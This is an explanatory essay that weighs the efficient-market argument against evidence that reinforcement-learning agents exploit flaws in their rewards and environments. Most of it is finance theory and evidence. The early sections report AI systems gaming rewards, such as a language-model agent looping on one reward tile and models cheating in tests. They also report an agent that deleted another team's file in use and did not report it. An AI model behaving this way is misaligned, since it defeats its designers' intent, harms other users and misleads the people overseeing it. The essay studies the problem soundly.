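# Do efficient markets show that competition removes exploitable flaws?

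## Why markets are raised against the evidence from simulators

Many AI systems learn by trial and error inside a simulator, a computer program that stands in for some part of the world. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the designers write a rule that gives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the system to earn more. Quite often the system earns a high reward in a way its designers neither wanted nor foresaw, sometimes by exploiting a bug in the simulator. Some people infer that a capable AI would find similar loopholes in the real world. Others point to financial markets, where many skilled people hunt for easy profits and those profits vanish quickly. If the rest of the world is like that, there may be few loopholes left for an AI to find.

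### What happened in the simulators

Code Bullet, a programmer who makes videos about machine learning, built a roughly human figure out of simulated blocks and tried to train it to walk, but it never did. From a standing start, its legs folded into a W underneath it and hooked together, and it slid across the ground on its side. A bug in the simulated physics made this possible, and nothing in the training ruled it out.

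In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used the sliding robot as one of around 60 cases they had collected. They call the pattern specification gaming, which means behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its author wanted. Some cases don't involve a bug. In the computer game Coast Runners, the designers wanted an AI to finish a boat race as fast as possible, and to help it do so they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks on the course. The boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. The game's code worked as intended, but the scoring was flawed. Both the bug and the badly placed reward are exploitable flaws, features of a system that let an agent gain in a way the designers or other participants did not intend.

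The worrying inference starts from an observation by Krakovna and colleagues that a weak training method may miss an intricate loophole and settle on something close to what the designer intended, while a very good method may find it. Better methods therefore make a small mistake in the objective more harmful. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues give an example from Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers have studied for years. An improved training method produced a cartwheeling gait that beat all previous performance by so much that it broke the simulator. The paper also warns of catastrophic results from unintended behaviour in real settings, naming autonomous vehicles, content recommendation and algorithmic trading.

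Newer systems still do this. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a text version of a boat race, played on a small grid where arrow tiles around the circuit gave a reward. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile, collected the reward and stepped back, even though its written reasoning described this back-and-forth movement. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed proper laps. The result is a little less damning than it sounds, because the prompts didn't state the goal of the race. When Çağatan and Zhao told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its score for real progress rose from about −9 to 22, still well short of the maximum of about 45.

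The newest models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security firm Gray Swan measures this by running agents through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that the worst of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 62.8%. One agent, told to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The margins of error are wide with so few scenarios, but not wide enough to explain a gap between 1% and 60%. The difficulty of the task also matters. Gui found in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) that on hard programming problems nearly every model went looking for the answer instead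 of working it out. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers wrote in *training a misaligned reward seeker* that the industry still had no general solution.

### The objection that reality has no simulator bugs

Krakovna and colleagues raised the obvious objection to their own bug examples, that an AI working in the real world has no simulator to break. Real friction and gravity contain no coding errors, so a real robot that folded its legs like the simulated one would presumably lie on the floor instead of sliding. In *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Nathan Lambert of the machine learning newsletter Interconnects adds that physical bodies move far more slowly than computers calculate. An agent in the physical world therefore learns the results of its attempts slowly, which blocks some of the most extreme exploits.

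Krakovna and colleagues reply that the root of the problem was the designer's assumption, rather than the bug. Whoever designed the walking task assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the simulated body would behave like a real one. The assumption was false, and training led the agent to a case where it failed. Designers of real-world tasks make assumptions too. Engineers who build an AI to improve traffic flow may take it for granted that the system that routes the traffic has no software bugs or security holes, and a clever enough agent could find one. Such an assumption can do damage even if nobody writes it down. More likely, the designer never thought of the detail, and more complicated tasks have more details to miss.

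The traffic system is hypothetical, but Skalse and colleagues list two cases that happened outside any simulator. In one, from 2002, researchers used an automated search to design an electronic circuit with its own oscillator, a component that produces a regular signal. The search instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. In the other, which involved no AI, universities turned down their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. So the reply holds up, because people and machines both find flaws in systems that are not simulations.

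Lambert also tells Interconnects readers to expect exploits in digital systems, where feedback is fast. When an AI manages email, schedules or bank accounts, the digital system is the real environment, so there is no gap between simulation and reality, and feedback arrives within a server's response time.

A collection of 60 striking cases is a poor guide to how often a search for flaws would succeed outside a simulator, because it leaves out the searches that found nothing. A stock exchange is a useful test because it is a digital system with rules written by people, feedback is almost immediate, and anyone who finds a flaw gets paid. By Lambert's reasoning, it should be full of exploits. If newcomers still struggle to find any, the reason cannot be that the exchange is part of the bug-free physical world.

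### How a stock market works

A share is part-ownership of a company, and it entitles the owner to part of whatever the company pays out in future. People trade shares on a stock exchange, which is now mostly a computer system that matches orders. Buyers enter the most they will pay and sellers enter the least they will accept, and a trade takes place when a buyer's price is at least as high as a seller's. No official sets the price. The price reported in the news is that of the latest trade, and it moves with the balance of orders. If people want to buy more shares at $40 than others will sell at that price, the most eager buyers have to bid higher.

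The price therefore depends on what traders believe about the company's future, and those beliefs can be wrong. Suppose a share trades at $40 and a careful analyst has good grounds for valuing it at $50. That is a pricing mistake, meaning a price that differs from the asset's value in a direction someone could predict. She can buy at $40 and wait for other traders to agree with her.

If she thinks the share is worth only $30, she can profit from a fall by short selling, even if she owns no shares. She borrows 100 shares, usually for a fee, and immediately sells them for $4,000. Later she buys 100 shares and returns them to the lender. If the price has dropped to $30 by then, she pays $3,000 and keeps $1,000, less the fee. If it has risen to $60, she pays $6,000 and loses $2,000. Her possible loss has no limit, because the price can keep rising. Without short selling, only people who already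 owned the share could act on the belief that it was overpriced.

In its purest form, arbitrage requires no opinion about a company's prospects. A trader buys something where it is cheap and sells the same thing, or an equivalent, where it is expensive. If a share costs $50.00 on one exchange and $50.20 on another, a trader who buys 10,000 shares on the first and sells 10,000 on the second at the same moment makes $2,000 before costs. She ends up holding no shares, so what happens to the company afterward doesn't affect her profit.

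Such a profit attracts other traders because they can see both prices, the reward is cash, and anyone who spots the gap can repeat the trade with larger sums, borrowed if necessary. Less obvious mistakes attract people too, but cost more to find. *Refactoring EMH*, an essay on the efficient market hypothesis (roughly, the idea that prices already reflect the available information), compares the search for such mistakes to cryptocurrency mining. Miners who add computing power make the work harder for everyone, until mining costs nearly as much as the coins are worth. Investment firms likewise keep hiring analysts until one more would not find enough to cover the salary.

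However, even a very good market has to leave some profit for the investors who keep its prices accurate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described this difficulty as a paradox in 1980, as a World Economic Forum (2015) article recounts. Prices become accurate only because well-informed investors work at it, and those investors would stop if prices were already perfect.

### The argument from markets

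People apply the same reasoning outside finance. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described a common presumption, which he likened to the efficient market hypothesis, that if an idea were any good, someone would have tried it already, and that if a big company could make a fortune by fixing an irritating product, it would have done so. He did not endorse this presumption, and his theme was how often people leave obvious improvements undone.

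Applied to AI, the market argument is that someone would already have found the loophole. This short version omits several steps, so the reconstruction below includes them all.

1. Many capable searchers earn a reward for finding flaws, so they find them. In a stock market the searchers are professional traders, analysts and the programs they write, and the reward is profit.

2. Using a flaw removes it. A trader who buys a share because it is too cheap adds to the demand for it, which pushes the price up towards its value. The sliding robot is a contrast: it could slide a million times and the simulated physics would stay just as broken.

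3. Nothing stops the searchers from using a flaw to the full. A trader who takes a small profit and leaves most of the mistake in place has not done the work that the argument needs. She must have the money, the permission and the nerve to go on until the price is right.

4. The searchers compete and do not create new flaws. Traders who agreed among themselves to leave a mistake alone could keep it alive and share the proceeds. And if trading itself knocked prices away from their proper values, the searchers would be adding to the stock of flaws while they drew it down.

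5. A new AI entrant is not far better than the searchers already there. Traders can remove only the mistakes that they are able to see. An AI that sees about as much as they do arrives to find those mistakes gone.

6. Other environments that matter are like markets. An AI may act on software, laws, company procedures, online platforms or government offices. To carry the lesson over, people must already be searching those places for flaws as hard as traders search the stock market, and flaws there must disappear with use in the same way.

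The conclusion is that exploitable flaws are scarce for AI in the real world.

The market argument is about how many chances to cheat exist, and has little to do with how inclined an agent is to take them. Gray Swan measures how often an agent cheats when a test gives it the chance. Someone could accept all of those figures and still think the world offers far fewer chances than a test does, because competitors have already found and removed flaws in the world, while nobody has done so in the test. Likewise, if a model never cheated in any test, we would learn nothing from that about how many flaws the world contains.

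Premises 1 to 4 are only about finance. They describe a market with people in it, and together they would explain why an ordinary investor finds no easy money there. Premise 5 introduces AI, and premise 6 is no longer about the stock market, so an expert on share prices could be sure of the first four and have no particular view on the last two. None of the six is true by definition, so each has to be checked separately against theory and evidence. Financial economists have spent decades on both, and they have several competing ideas of what an efficient market is.

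## What it means for a market to be efficient or inexploitable

The most widely used definition comes from the economist Eugene Fama, who called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information (*Efficient Capital Markets*, 1970). Anyone who relies on that information alone can then expect only the normal return for the risk she takes. How strict the definition is depends on which information counts as available, so Fama set out three versions.

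The weak form covers only past prices. In a weak-form efficient market, a rule such as "buy whatever rose yesterday" earns nothing extra. The semi-strong form covers everything the public can find out, including company accounts and profit announcements, so an investor who studies the annual report after its release is too late to gain from it. The strong form covers everything anybody knows, even a chief executive's private knowledge of an unannounced merger.

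Fama concluded that the evidence of the time supported the weak and semi-strong forms. The strong form had two clear exceptions. Company insiders often knew things that prices did not yet reflect. So did specialists, the dealers who ran trading in particular shares on the big American exchanges. Only specialists could see customers' orders waiting for the price to reach a set level, and they profited from that knowledge.

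Professional fund managers seemed to have no such advantage. Fama relied on Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds (funds that pool savers' money and choose investments for them) from 1955 to 1964. Jensen compared each fund with a mixture of the whole market and a safe asset that carried the same risk. After ten years, savers in the average fund had about 15% less than the mixture would have given them. Once Jensen added back sales commissions, fees and trading costs, the average fund did almost as well as the mixture. The result fits premise 1 of the market argument, that well-rewarded searchers find the flaws, because even experts had nothing left to find. But Franzoni (2026), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, warns finance students that the result would look the same if the managers had no skill. Franzoni also lists later studies that found some managers who kept beating the market.

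An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a share with a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the average change is zero (0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15), so nobody can expect to gain by buying the share or selling it short. For the same reason, a crash does not refute efficiency unless someone could have predicted it, as the economist John Cochrane explains in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*. Yudkowsky also stresses that efficiency is relative to somebody's knowledge, so a price that is unpredictable to an amateur may be predictable to an insider, or to a machine much more intelligent than either.

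### Why nobody can test efficiency on its own

Suppose shares in small companies have returned 12% a year for decades, while the market as a whole has returned 8%. If small companies are no riskier than others, their shares were priced too low and investors missed an easy gain. But small companies may be more likely to fail in a recession, when shareholders most need the money. In that case the extra four points may be fair compensation for the risk, and the prices may have been right.

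To decide between these explanations, a researcher needs a model of risk that gives the normal return for each share. She subtracts this from the actual return to get alpha, the return above what the risk would justify. If alpha is not zero, either the market has made a mistake or her model of risk is wrong, and she cannot tell which from the data alone. This is the joint hypothesis problem. Because of it, Fama (1991) wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to the first review, that market efficiency "per se is not testable". Most models of risk also assume that markets are efficient, so a test of the model is a test of the market too. In an autobiographical essay, *My Life in Finance*, Fama wrote that the two are "forever joined at the hip".

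The ambiguity applies to large effects as well as small ones. By 1991 some estimates suggested that as much as 40% of the variation in share returns over two to ten years was predictable. Some researchers attributed this to bubbles, in which prices drift far above any sensible value and later fall back. Others thought that investors rationally demand higher returns in some years than in others, which lowers prices in those years and raises the returns that follow. Fama leaned toward the rational explanation, but admitted that the tests did not establish it and that some of the apparent predictability might be due to chance.

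The problem nearly disappears over very short periods, so tests over such periods are the cleanest available. The market rises by about 0.04% on an average day, as Franzoni notes, so almost any model of risk gives the same normal return for a single day. If a share jumps 5% on the day of a profit announcement and then doesn't drift further, a researcher can safely say that the price absorbed the news quickly.

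Historical data can also contain patterns that no investor could have used. Franzoni describes investors who do not know what dividend a company will pay on average and have to estimate it from past payments. If the dividend is unusually large one year by luck, investors raise their estimate and the price goes up. When dividends return to normal in later years, the price falls. A researcher with the full record finds that high prices came before poor returns. But the investors reasoned correctly from the information they had, and the researcher would earn nothing extra by betting on the pattern in the years that follow.

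The number of unexplained patterns in share returns is therefore a bad measure of pricing mistakes, because some of the patterns are compensation for risk and some could be seen only in hindsight. Finding out whether a newcomer could make money requires a narrower question.

### Prices that are wrong but offer no profit

In a debate with Fama published by the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, the economist Richard Thaler split the efficient-market hypothesis into two questions: "Can you beat the market and are prices right?" Fama replied that the hypothesis was a model, and so not completely true, but a good approximation for almost every purpose. Yudkowsky's book helps with cases where Thaler's questions have different answers. A market is inexploitable if it offers no profit to a new entrant, even if some of its prices are predictably wrong.

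Yudkowsky's main example is housing. Imagine a town where 10,000 houses are for sale and 20,000 foolish buyers believe that prices can only go up. Another 10,000 people, all professional investors, can see that the local oil business may collapse and bring house prices down. They cannot sell a house short, because no identical one exists to hand back later, so they can only refuse to buy. The foolish buyers outbid each other until half of them give up, and the price stays too high. Someone who already owns a house there can gain by selling it, but nobody else can profit from knowing that prices are too high. Any investor could buy an underpriced house, however, so Yudkowsky expects an excited housing market to contain many overpriced houses and few bargains.

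The evidence on real houses fits this fairly well. Case and Shiller (1989) studied repeat sales of 39,210 homes in and around Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and San Francisco from 1970 to 1986, and found that prices that rose in one year tended to rise again in the next. Prices also did not seem to reflect real interest rates. A family that was going to buy a home anyway could gain by choosing when to buy, but only modestly, because the price of any individual house was hard to forecast. A speculator with no use for a house would also have had to pay the costs of buying and selling one.

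Shares in young private companies cannot easily be sold short either. Color Labs, a photo-sharing startup, raised $41 million, including $20 million from the well-known investment firm Sequoia Capital. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News widely predicted that it would fail. It did, and the team went to Apple for $7 million. The commenters were right about the price and made nothing from it. (A good forecast about one startup may of course be luck, and nobody keeps a tally of the forum's bad ones.)

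In Yudkowsky's third case, the obstacle was fees and limits. During the 2016 US presidential election, traders on PredictIt, a small American betting market, put Hillary Clinton's chance at 60%, while those on Betfair, a larger international one, put it at 80%. Someone able to use both could have bought a Clinton share for 60 cents on PredictIt and a Trump share for 20 cents on Betfair. One of the two would pay $1, so spending 80 cents would bring a nearly certain 25% profit.

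But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, which would have cut the payout on a winning Clinton share from $1 to about 91 cents. It also let each person put at most $850 into a contract. The largest possible bet would have gained about $160 before tax if Clinton won, too little for any professional firm to set up a trading operation. Yudkowsky, an American with limited access to foreign betting markets, estimated that buying the Clinton shares alone would bring him little more than $30 after tax. He concluded that the two prices would have matched without the fees, taxes and limits.

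The 2024 election offers a rough check. Traders could bet on Donald Trump at Kalshi and Polymarket, two much larger prediction markets. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Polymarket's price averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's and one to two points above Betfair's. The gap was that small even though a single trader had reportedly built up a Trump position of more than $30 million on Polymarket. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), which compares prices across platforms, assumes a 1.5% fee on Kalshi and a one-cent difference between buying and selling prices on each site. At those rates, a trader who bet one way on Kalshi and the other way on Polymarket would spend nearly two cents of the 2.4-cent gap on costs, so the gap was about as large as the cost of removing it.

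Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025) reported that PredictIt had since raised its limit from $850 to $3,500 and dropped a cap of 5,000 traders per market. These changes give traders more reason to close a gap like the one in 2016, though doing so would still hardly be worth a large firm's time.

Yudkowsky uses a third term, adequate, for a system in which people have already done the obviously valuable things. Seasonal affective disorder is a depression that comes with dark winters, and the usual treatment is half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp. This did not work for his wife, so he hung more than 100 strong bulbs around their home, which seemed mostly to cure her. He looked for a study of this approach and found none. One patient proves little about the treatment, but the lack of a study still needs explaining. Medical researchers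 compete hard for publications and grants, and an odd experiment with light bulbs might bring them neither. A newcomer would struggle to beat them at winning grants, but could still find a useful treatment they had not tried.

The same point limits what fierce competition can show about AI, because competition removes opportunities to gain what the competitors want. In the boat race game Coast Runners, nobody else was trying to collect the green blocks. An AI agent rewarded for something other than money may be the only one looking for it, even among many people looking for money.

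### Why some mistakes have to remain

Competition cannot make prices perfect, even where everyone wants money. Grossman and Stiglitz worked out the paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), using a model in which traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's payoff has two parts, one that a trader can learn in advance by paying a cost c, and one that nobody can learn. Traders who pay are informed. The rest see only the price, but they understand that informed traders push it up on good news and down on bad.

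If the price revealed everything the informed traders had learned, they would all stop paying c for information. But then the price would reveal nothing, and a single person who paid for information could trade at an advantage over everybody else. As long as c was not too high, someone would start paying again, so neither fully revealing prices nor a market without informed traders can last.

Grossman and Stiglitz avoid this problem by including noise in their model, in the form of random changes in the supply of the risky asset that uninformed traders cannot see. When the price is high, these traders can't tell whether informed traders have good news or the asset is merely scarce, so they can infer only part of the news from the price. People keep paying for information until the advantage of having it only just covers the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree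 of disequilibrium", in which prices remain wrong by enough to compensate traders for gathering information.

The model also gives the size of the error. Let H be the share of the variation in the learnable part that the price fails to reveal. Let a measure how strongly traders dislike risk, and let q measure the quality of the information, as the ratio of the learnable variation to the unlearnable. Then, as long as some traders are informed and others are not,

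H = (e^(2ac) − 1) / q.

If a × c is 0.1 and q is 1, the price leaves out about 22% of the news. If the cost then falls by 90%, the price leaves out about 2%. Traders who dislike risk more make smaller bets on what they know, so the price leaves out more of the news. The formula does not include the amount of noise. More noise makes the price harder to read, but it also makes information more valuable, and in the model just enough extra traders buy information to cancel the effect.

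In a later model by Garleanu and Pedersen, which Franzoni presents under the heading "efficiently inefficient", savers also have to spend money to find good fund managers. Managers earn enough to cover their research, and the savers who find them earn enough extra to cover the cost of searching. A rich pension fund can afford this search more easily than a household, which may be why larger investors tend to do better.

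By 1991 Fama was calling the extreme version of efficiency "surely false", because information and trading are never free. He preferred a weaker version that he credited to Jensen, in which prices reflect information until acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. Premise 1 needs the same amendment, because rewarded searchers find only the flaws that are worth the effort of finding.

### How many searchers a flaw attracts

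Suppose a market contains one flaw, worth V to whoever exploits it. Each search costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If n people search, the chance that they all miss the flaw is (1−p)^n. Only one person can profit from it, and each searcher is equally likely to be that person, so each expects to gain V(1−(1−p)^n)/n before the cost of searching. People keep joining the search as long as this expected gain is at least c.

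Take p = 0.3, so that a single search finds the flaw three times in ten.

| Value of the flaw (V) | Cost of a search (c) | Number of searchers | Chance that all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 4% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 29 | about 0.003% |

Nobody searches for the flaw worth 3, because a lone searcher would spend 1 to gain an expected 0.9. A person who kept searching until she succeeded would spend c/p on average, here about 3.33, and that is the real cost of finding the flaw. Competition can remove flaws worth more than this, but it does so reliably only when they are worth a good deal more. People search for the flaw worth 4, but it still survives about half the time. Nine people search for the flaw worth 10, spending 9 in total to gain an expected 9.6, so as a group they earn little beyond their costs.

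On a stock exchange, V can be very large because it grows with the size of the trade. A predictable error of one cent in a share price is worth $1 to someone who buys 100 shares and $100,000 to a firm that buys ten million, if nothing stops the firm from trading on that scale. On PredictIt, the betting limit kept V tiny. The premise is therefore much safer for big, heavily traded shares than for small markets, or for settings outside finance where someone who finds a flaw can use it only once.

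The last row of the table suggests that AI should make markets more efficient by making searches cheaper. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, accepts that language models have cut the cost of reading company filings and news to almost nothing. But a searcher also has to check what she finds. If an investor tests 10,000 trading signals and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, she will accept about 500 that mean nothing. Fama had this problem as a student, when he worked for a stock market forecasting service. In *My Life in Finance* he recalls that his schemes always worked on the data he had used to design them and never worked on new data.

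So c has to include the cost of checking, which has fallen much less than the cost of reading. Simonian goes further and predicts, from argument rather than measurement, that cheap searching may leave some markets less efficient, as firms trade on patterns that are not there. This conflicts with the Grossman–Stiglitz result that cheaper information makes prices more accurate, though in their model everyone who pays gets real information. If searchers often can't tell a real signal from a false one, Simonian's worry is reasonable.

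The table also assumes that the searches are independent, and this assumption matters more than any of the table's numbers. If all the searchers instead use the same method on the same data, either all of them find the flaw or none does, so the chance of discovery is 30% however many people search. Only three people then search for a flaw worth 10, and it survives 70% of the time, whereas nine independent searchers would miss it 4% of the time. If c falls to 0.1, thirty people search and the flaw still survives 70% of the time.

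Real searchers are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the method they share can never detect half of all flaws, and each search finds one of the others with probability 0.6. A lone searcher still succeeds 30% of the time. But a flaw worth 10 now attracts four searchers, who all miss it 51% of the time, and adding more searchers cannot bring that figure below 50%. Simonian expects something like this as investment firms come to rely on similar AI models with the same blind spots. Pricing mistakes that all the models miss would remain until somebody searched in a different way.

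## How trading on a pricing mistake removes it

Premise 2 of the market argument is that using a flaw removes it. This happens with share prices because of how an exchange matches orders. At any moment sellers have offers waiting at different prices, perhaps 1,000 shares at $40.01 and another 1,000 at $40.02. A buyer who wants 10,000 shares takes the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more. Sellers who notice a run of large purchases may also suspect that the buyer knows something, and raise their prices before she has finished. Her buying therefore moves the price towards what she thinks the shares are worth, an effect traders call price impact.

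### Why a lone trader leaves half the mistake

Suppose a share trades at $40 and is worth $41, so that the mistake m is $1.00. Every thousand shares that traders buy raises the price by a cent (k = $0.01). If they buy Q thousand shares between them and all pay the final price, the gain on each share is m − kQ. A trader whose own purchase is q thousand shares then earns, in thousands of dollars,

q(m − kQ).

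She makes the most profit by buying until m − kQ = kq. The left side is her gain on one more share, and the right side is how much buying that share adds to the total cost of her other shares. If n traders reason this way, each buys m/((n+1)k) thousand shares, and the remaining mistake is m/(n+1).

A trader with no rivals therefore buys 50,000 shares, stops when the price reaches $40.50 and earns $25,000. She knows the share is still 50 cents too cheap, but buying another thousand would earn her only $490 and, by raising the price a cent, add $500 to the cost of the first 50,000. If nine traders have found the mistake, each buys just 10,000 shares. A trader who raises the price by a cent then pays only $100 more for her own 10,000, while the other eight pay $800 more between them. The nine therefore keep buying until the price is $40.90, and earn $9,000 in total.

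| Traders | Shares bought in total | Mistake left over | Profit for each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 cents | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 20 cents | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| 9 | 90,000 | 10 cents | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 99 | 99,000 | 1 cent | $10 | $990 |

So even with unlimited money, a lone trader leaves half of the mistake in place, and rivals are needed to remove most of the rest. Nine traders who agreed to act as one would also stop at $40.50.

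The example assumes that the lone trader pays the final price for every share, which somewhat understates her profit. If she could buy in small pieces, each at the current price, without anyone noticing, she would keep buying until the price reached $41 and earn $50,000. Real traders split up large orders for this reason, so a single trader may remove more than half of a mistake.

Now suppose that finding the mistake costs each trader F. Each earns m²/(k(n+1)²), so traders keep arriving until this sum falls to F, and the mistake left over is then about √(kF). If F is $1,000, nine traders come and 10 cents remains. The original size of the mistake has dropped out of the formula. A $2 mistake would attract nineteen traders, and they would also leave 10 cents. (A mistake of less than 20 cents would attract nobody, since even a lone trader would earn less than $1,000 from it.)

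How easily the price moves does matter. In a small company whose stock few people trade, trading a thousand shares might move the price by 10 cents instead of one cent. Only two traders would then find the $1 mistake worth trading on, and they would leave 33 cents of it uncorrected. If the example is roughly right, pricing mistakes should shrink when more people learn about them and when trading gets cheaper, and they should last longest in the shares of small companies.

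### What happened after economists published return patterns

Finance journals offer a way to check, because publishing a pattern in returns makes it known to everyone at once. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such patterns from 80 studies. Each was a feature of a company that had predicted its share's return, such as the share's recent performance or its price relative to the company's sales. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and selling short the fifth predicted to do worst. In the years the original studies covered, the average pattern returned 0.58% a month.

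Such a return might fall later for two reasons. One is data mining, in which researchers publish patterns that worked only by luck, like the schemes Fama devised as a student. A lucky pattern stops working after the researchers' data end, whether or not anybody reads the article. The other reason is informed trading, which starts when investors learn about the pattern. On average, a study was published 56 months after its data ended. In that gap, luck no longer raised the return, but few investors knew about the pattern.

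Returns were 26% lower in the gap between the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. Luck can therefore account for at most 26 percentage points of the fall, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 to trading by investors who had learned from the articles. The effect of trading may well be larger, because some investors see drafts before publication, and trading in the shares concerned had already picked up during the gap.

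The fall in returns after publication also helps with the joint hypothesis problem. If a pattern only compensated investors for risk, an article about it would give them no reason to trade differently, as Cochrane has argued, and the return would continue. A fall suggests that at least part of the return came from a pricing mistake.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have lowered returns even without publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared each pattern with the average of all the patterns in the same month, to remove anything that affected them all at once. Returns still fell by 53% after publication. Other changes also suggest that investors were trading on the patterns. Trading volume in the relevant shares rose by almost a fifth. Short sellers concentrated more on the shares expected to do badly, and the gap in short selling between these and the shares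 expected to do well roughly tripled, from 0.14% of a company's shares to about 0.46%. Before publication, a pattern's return tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished patterns. Afterwards it moved with those of the published ones, as one would expect if the same investors were now trading all of them.

The average pattern still earned 0.26% a month after publication, and patterns that relied on volatile or thinly traded shares earned more than the rest, in line with the example above. Returns stayed at their pre-publication level for about two years after an article came out and dropped further in the third and fourth, although McLean and Pontiff warn that dividing the data this finely makes the estimates less reliable.

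### How much of the fall was arbitrage

A falling return does not prove that arbitrage caused the fall. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists other possible causes, including changes in volatility, trading costs and the reward for bearing risk. The larger dispute is about how many of the patterns were ever real. This matters for premise 2 because traders can't remove a pattern that was only a fluke, so its disappearance is no evidence of what trading does.

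Hou, Xue and Zhang re-tested published patterns in 2020, and many failed. They found that many of the patterns came from microcaps, companies smaller than four-fifths of those on the New York Stock Exchange. Microcaps make up about 61% of listed companies but only 3.2% of the market's value, according to their figures as cited in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (Martineau, 2022). A study that gives each company equal weight therefore largely measures shares that a big investor can hardly buy. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (not the Jensen who studied mutual funds) replied in 2023 that most patterns hold up once the evidence is combined properly, according to *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026).

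Chen and Zimmermann took a more practical route. They rebuilt nearly all of the published patterns with one set of computer code and released the results for anyone to use. In this larger collection, too, returns roughly halved after publication. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, have now used it to ask what about 200 of the patterns would have earned for an investor who avoids the smallest companies. Their figures for the median pattern, in return per month before trading costs, are these:

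| Period | All shares | Largest companies, making up 90% of the market's value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 2006 onwards | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The original studies mostly covered the conditions in the top left corner of this table, while a fund manager today faces those in the bottom right. The cost of buying and selling the shares would wipe out the return that remains there. Citing earlier work by Chen and Velikov, Chen and Welch estimate that even a modest gap between buying and selling prices would cost someone trading on a typical pattern about 0.20% a month.

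Chen and Welch also checked whether a few patterns still worked after the rest had stopped. Each pattern has a t-statistic, its average return divided by the uncertainty in that average. If all 200 patterns were worthless, their t-statistics would still differ by luck, with a variance of about 1. Among the large companies after 2005, the variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of it reflected real differences between patterns. The best pattern earned 0.66% a month, but they estimated only 0.06% after allowing for luck. The few that still appeared to work were mostly measures of profitability, along with two variants of momentum.

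Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were real and that investors traded them away. Their table alone cannot prove this, because it divides the data by date rather than by publication, so luck in the original studies accounts for part of the drop. A rough calculation suggests that luck explains less than half of it. McLean and Pontiff's upper limit for the effect of luck is 26%, which would lower the return from 0.48% to about 0.36%, but the same shares returned only 0.19% after 2005. The table also can't separate the effects of publication and cheaper trading, and Chen and Welch think both mattered. Their result covers simple portfolios adjusted once a month. A firm that combines many patterns by machine learning, or that has private data, may still do better.

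Jacobs and Müller studied stock markets around the world and found that returns on these patterns fell little after publication outside the United States. Traders in other countries can read American journals just as easily, so publication alone evidently does not remove a pattern. Traders also need a cheap way to act on it, which is harder to find in many countries, particularly when the trade involves short selling. The same result counts against data mining as the whole explanation, because researchers found most of these patterns in American data, and a fluke in that data should not keep earning money in other countries.

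### Two patterns followed over decades

An average over 200 patterns doesn't show how any one of them disappeared, but economists have followed two in detail. The first concerns the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large American companies. Many funds, called index funds, copy the list and have to buy a company's shares when it joins, whatever the price. Joining isn't supposed to give any information about the company's prospects, so a jump in the price on that news looks like a pricing mistake.

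*The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2024) found that shares joining the S&P 500 in the 1980s rose by an average of 3.4% more than the index around the change. The figure was 7.4% in the 1990s, 5.2% in the 2000s, and below 1% in the 2010s, too small to distinguish from zero. Companies that left the index fell by 16.1% in the 1990s but by only 0.6% in the 2010s. Meanwhile, index funds went from buying almost none of a new member's shares in the early 1990s to buying over 6% of them by the end of the study. These larger purchases should have moved prices more, but the price effect nearly vanished.

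Part of the explanation is that more companies now join from the S&P MidCap, a list of medium-sized companies with its own index funds. They make up more than 70% of newcomers, up from about half in the 1990s. When one moves up, the MidCap funds have to sell its shares while the S&P 500 funds buy them. In the 2010s, companies that moved up lost 1.8% on average, while those that came from outside gained 5.4%. If 70% of newcomers lose 1.8% and 30% gain 5.4%, the average gain is about 0.4%. Newcomers from outside gained 6.7% in the mid-1990s, so their gain shrank only slightly.

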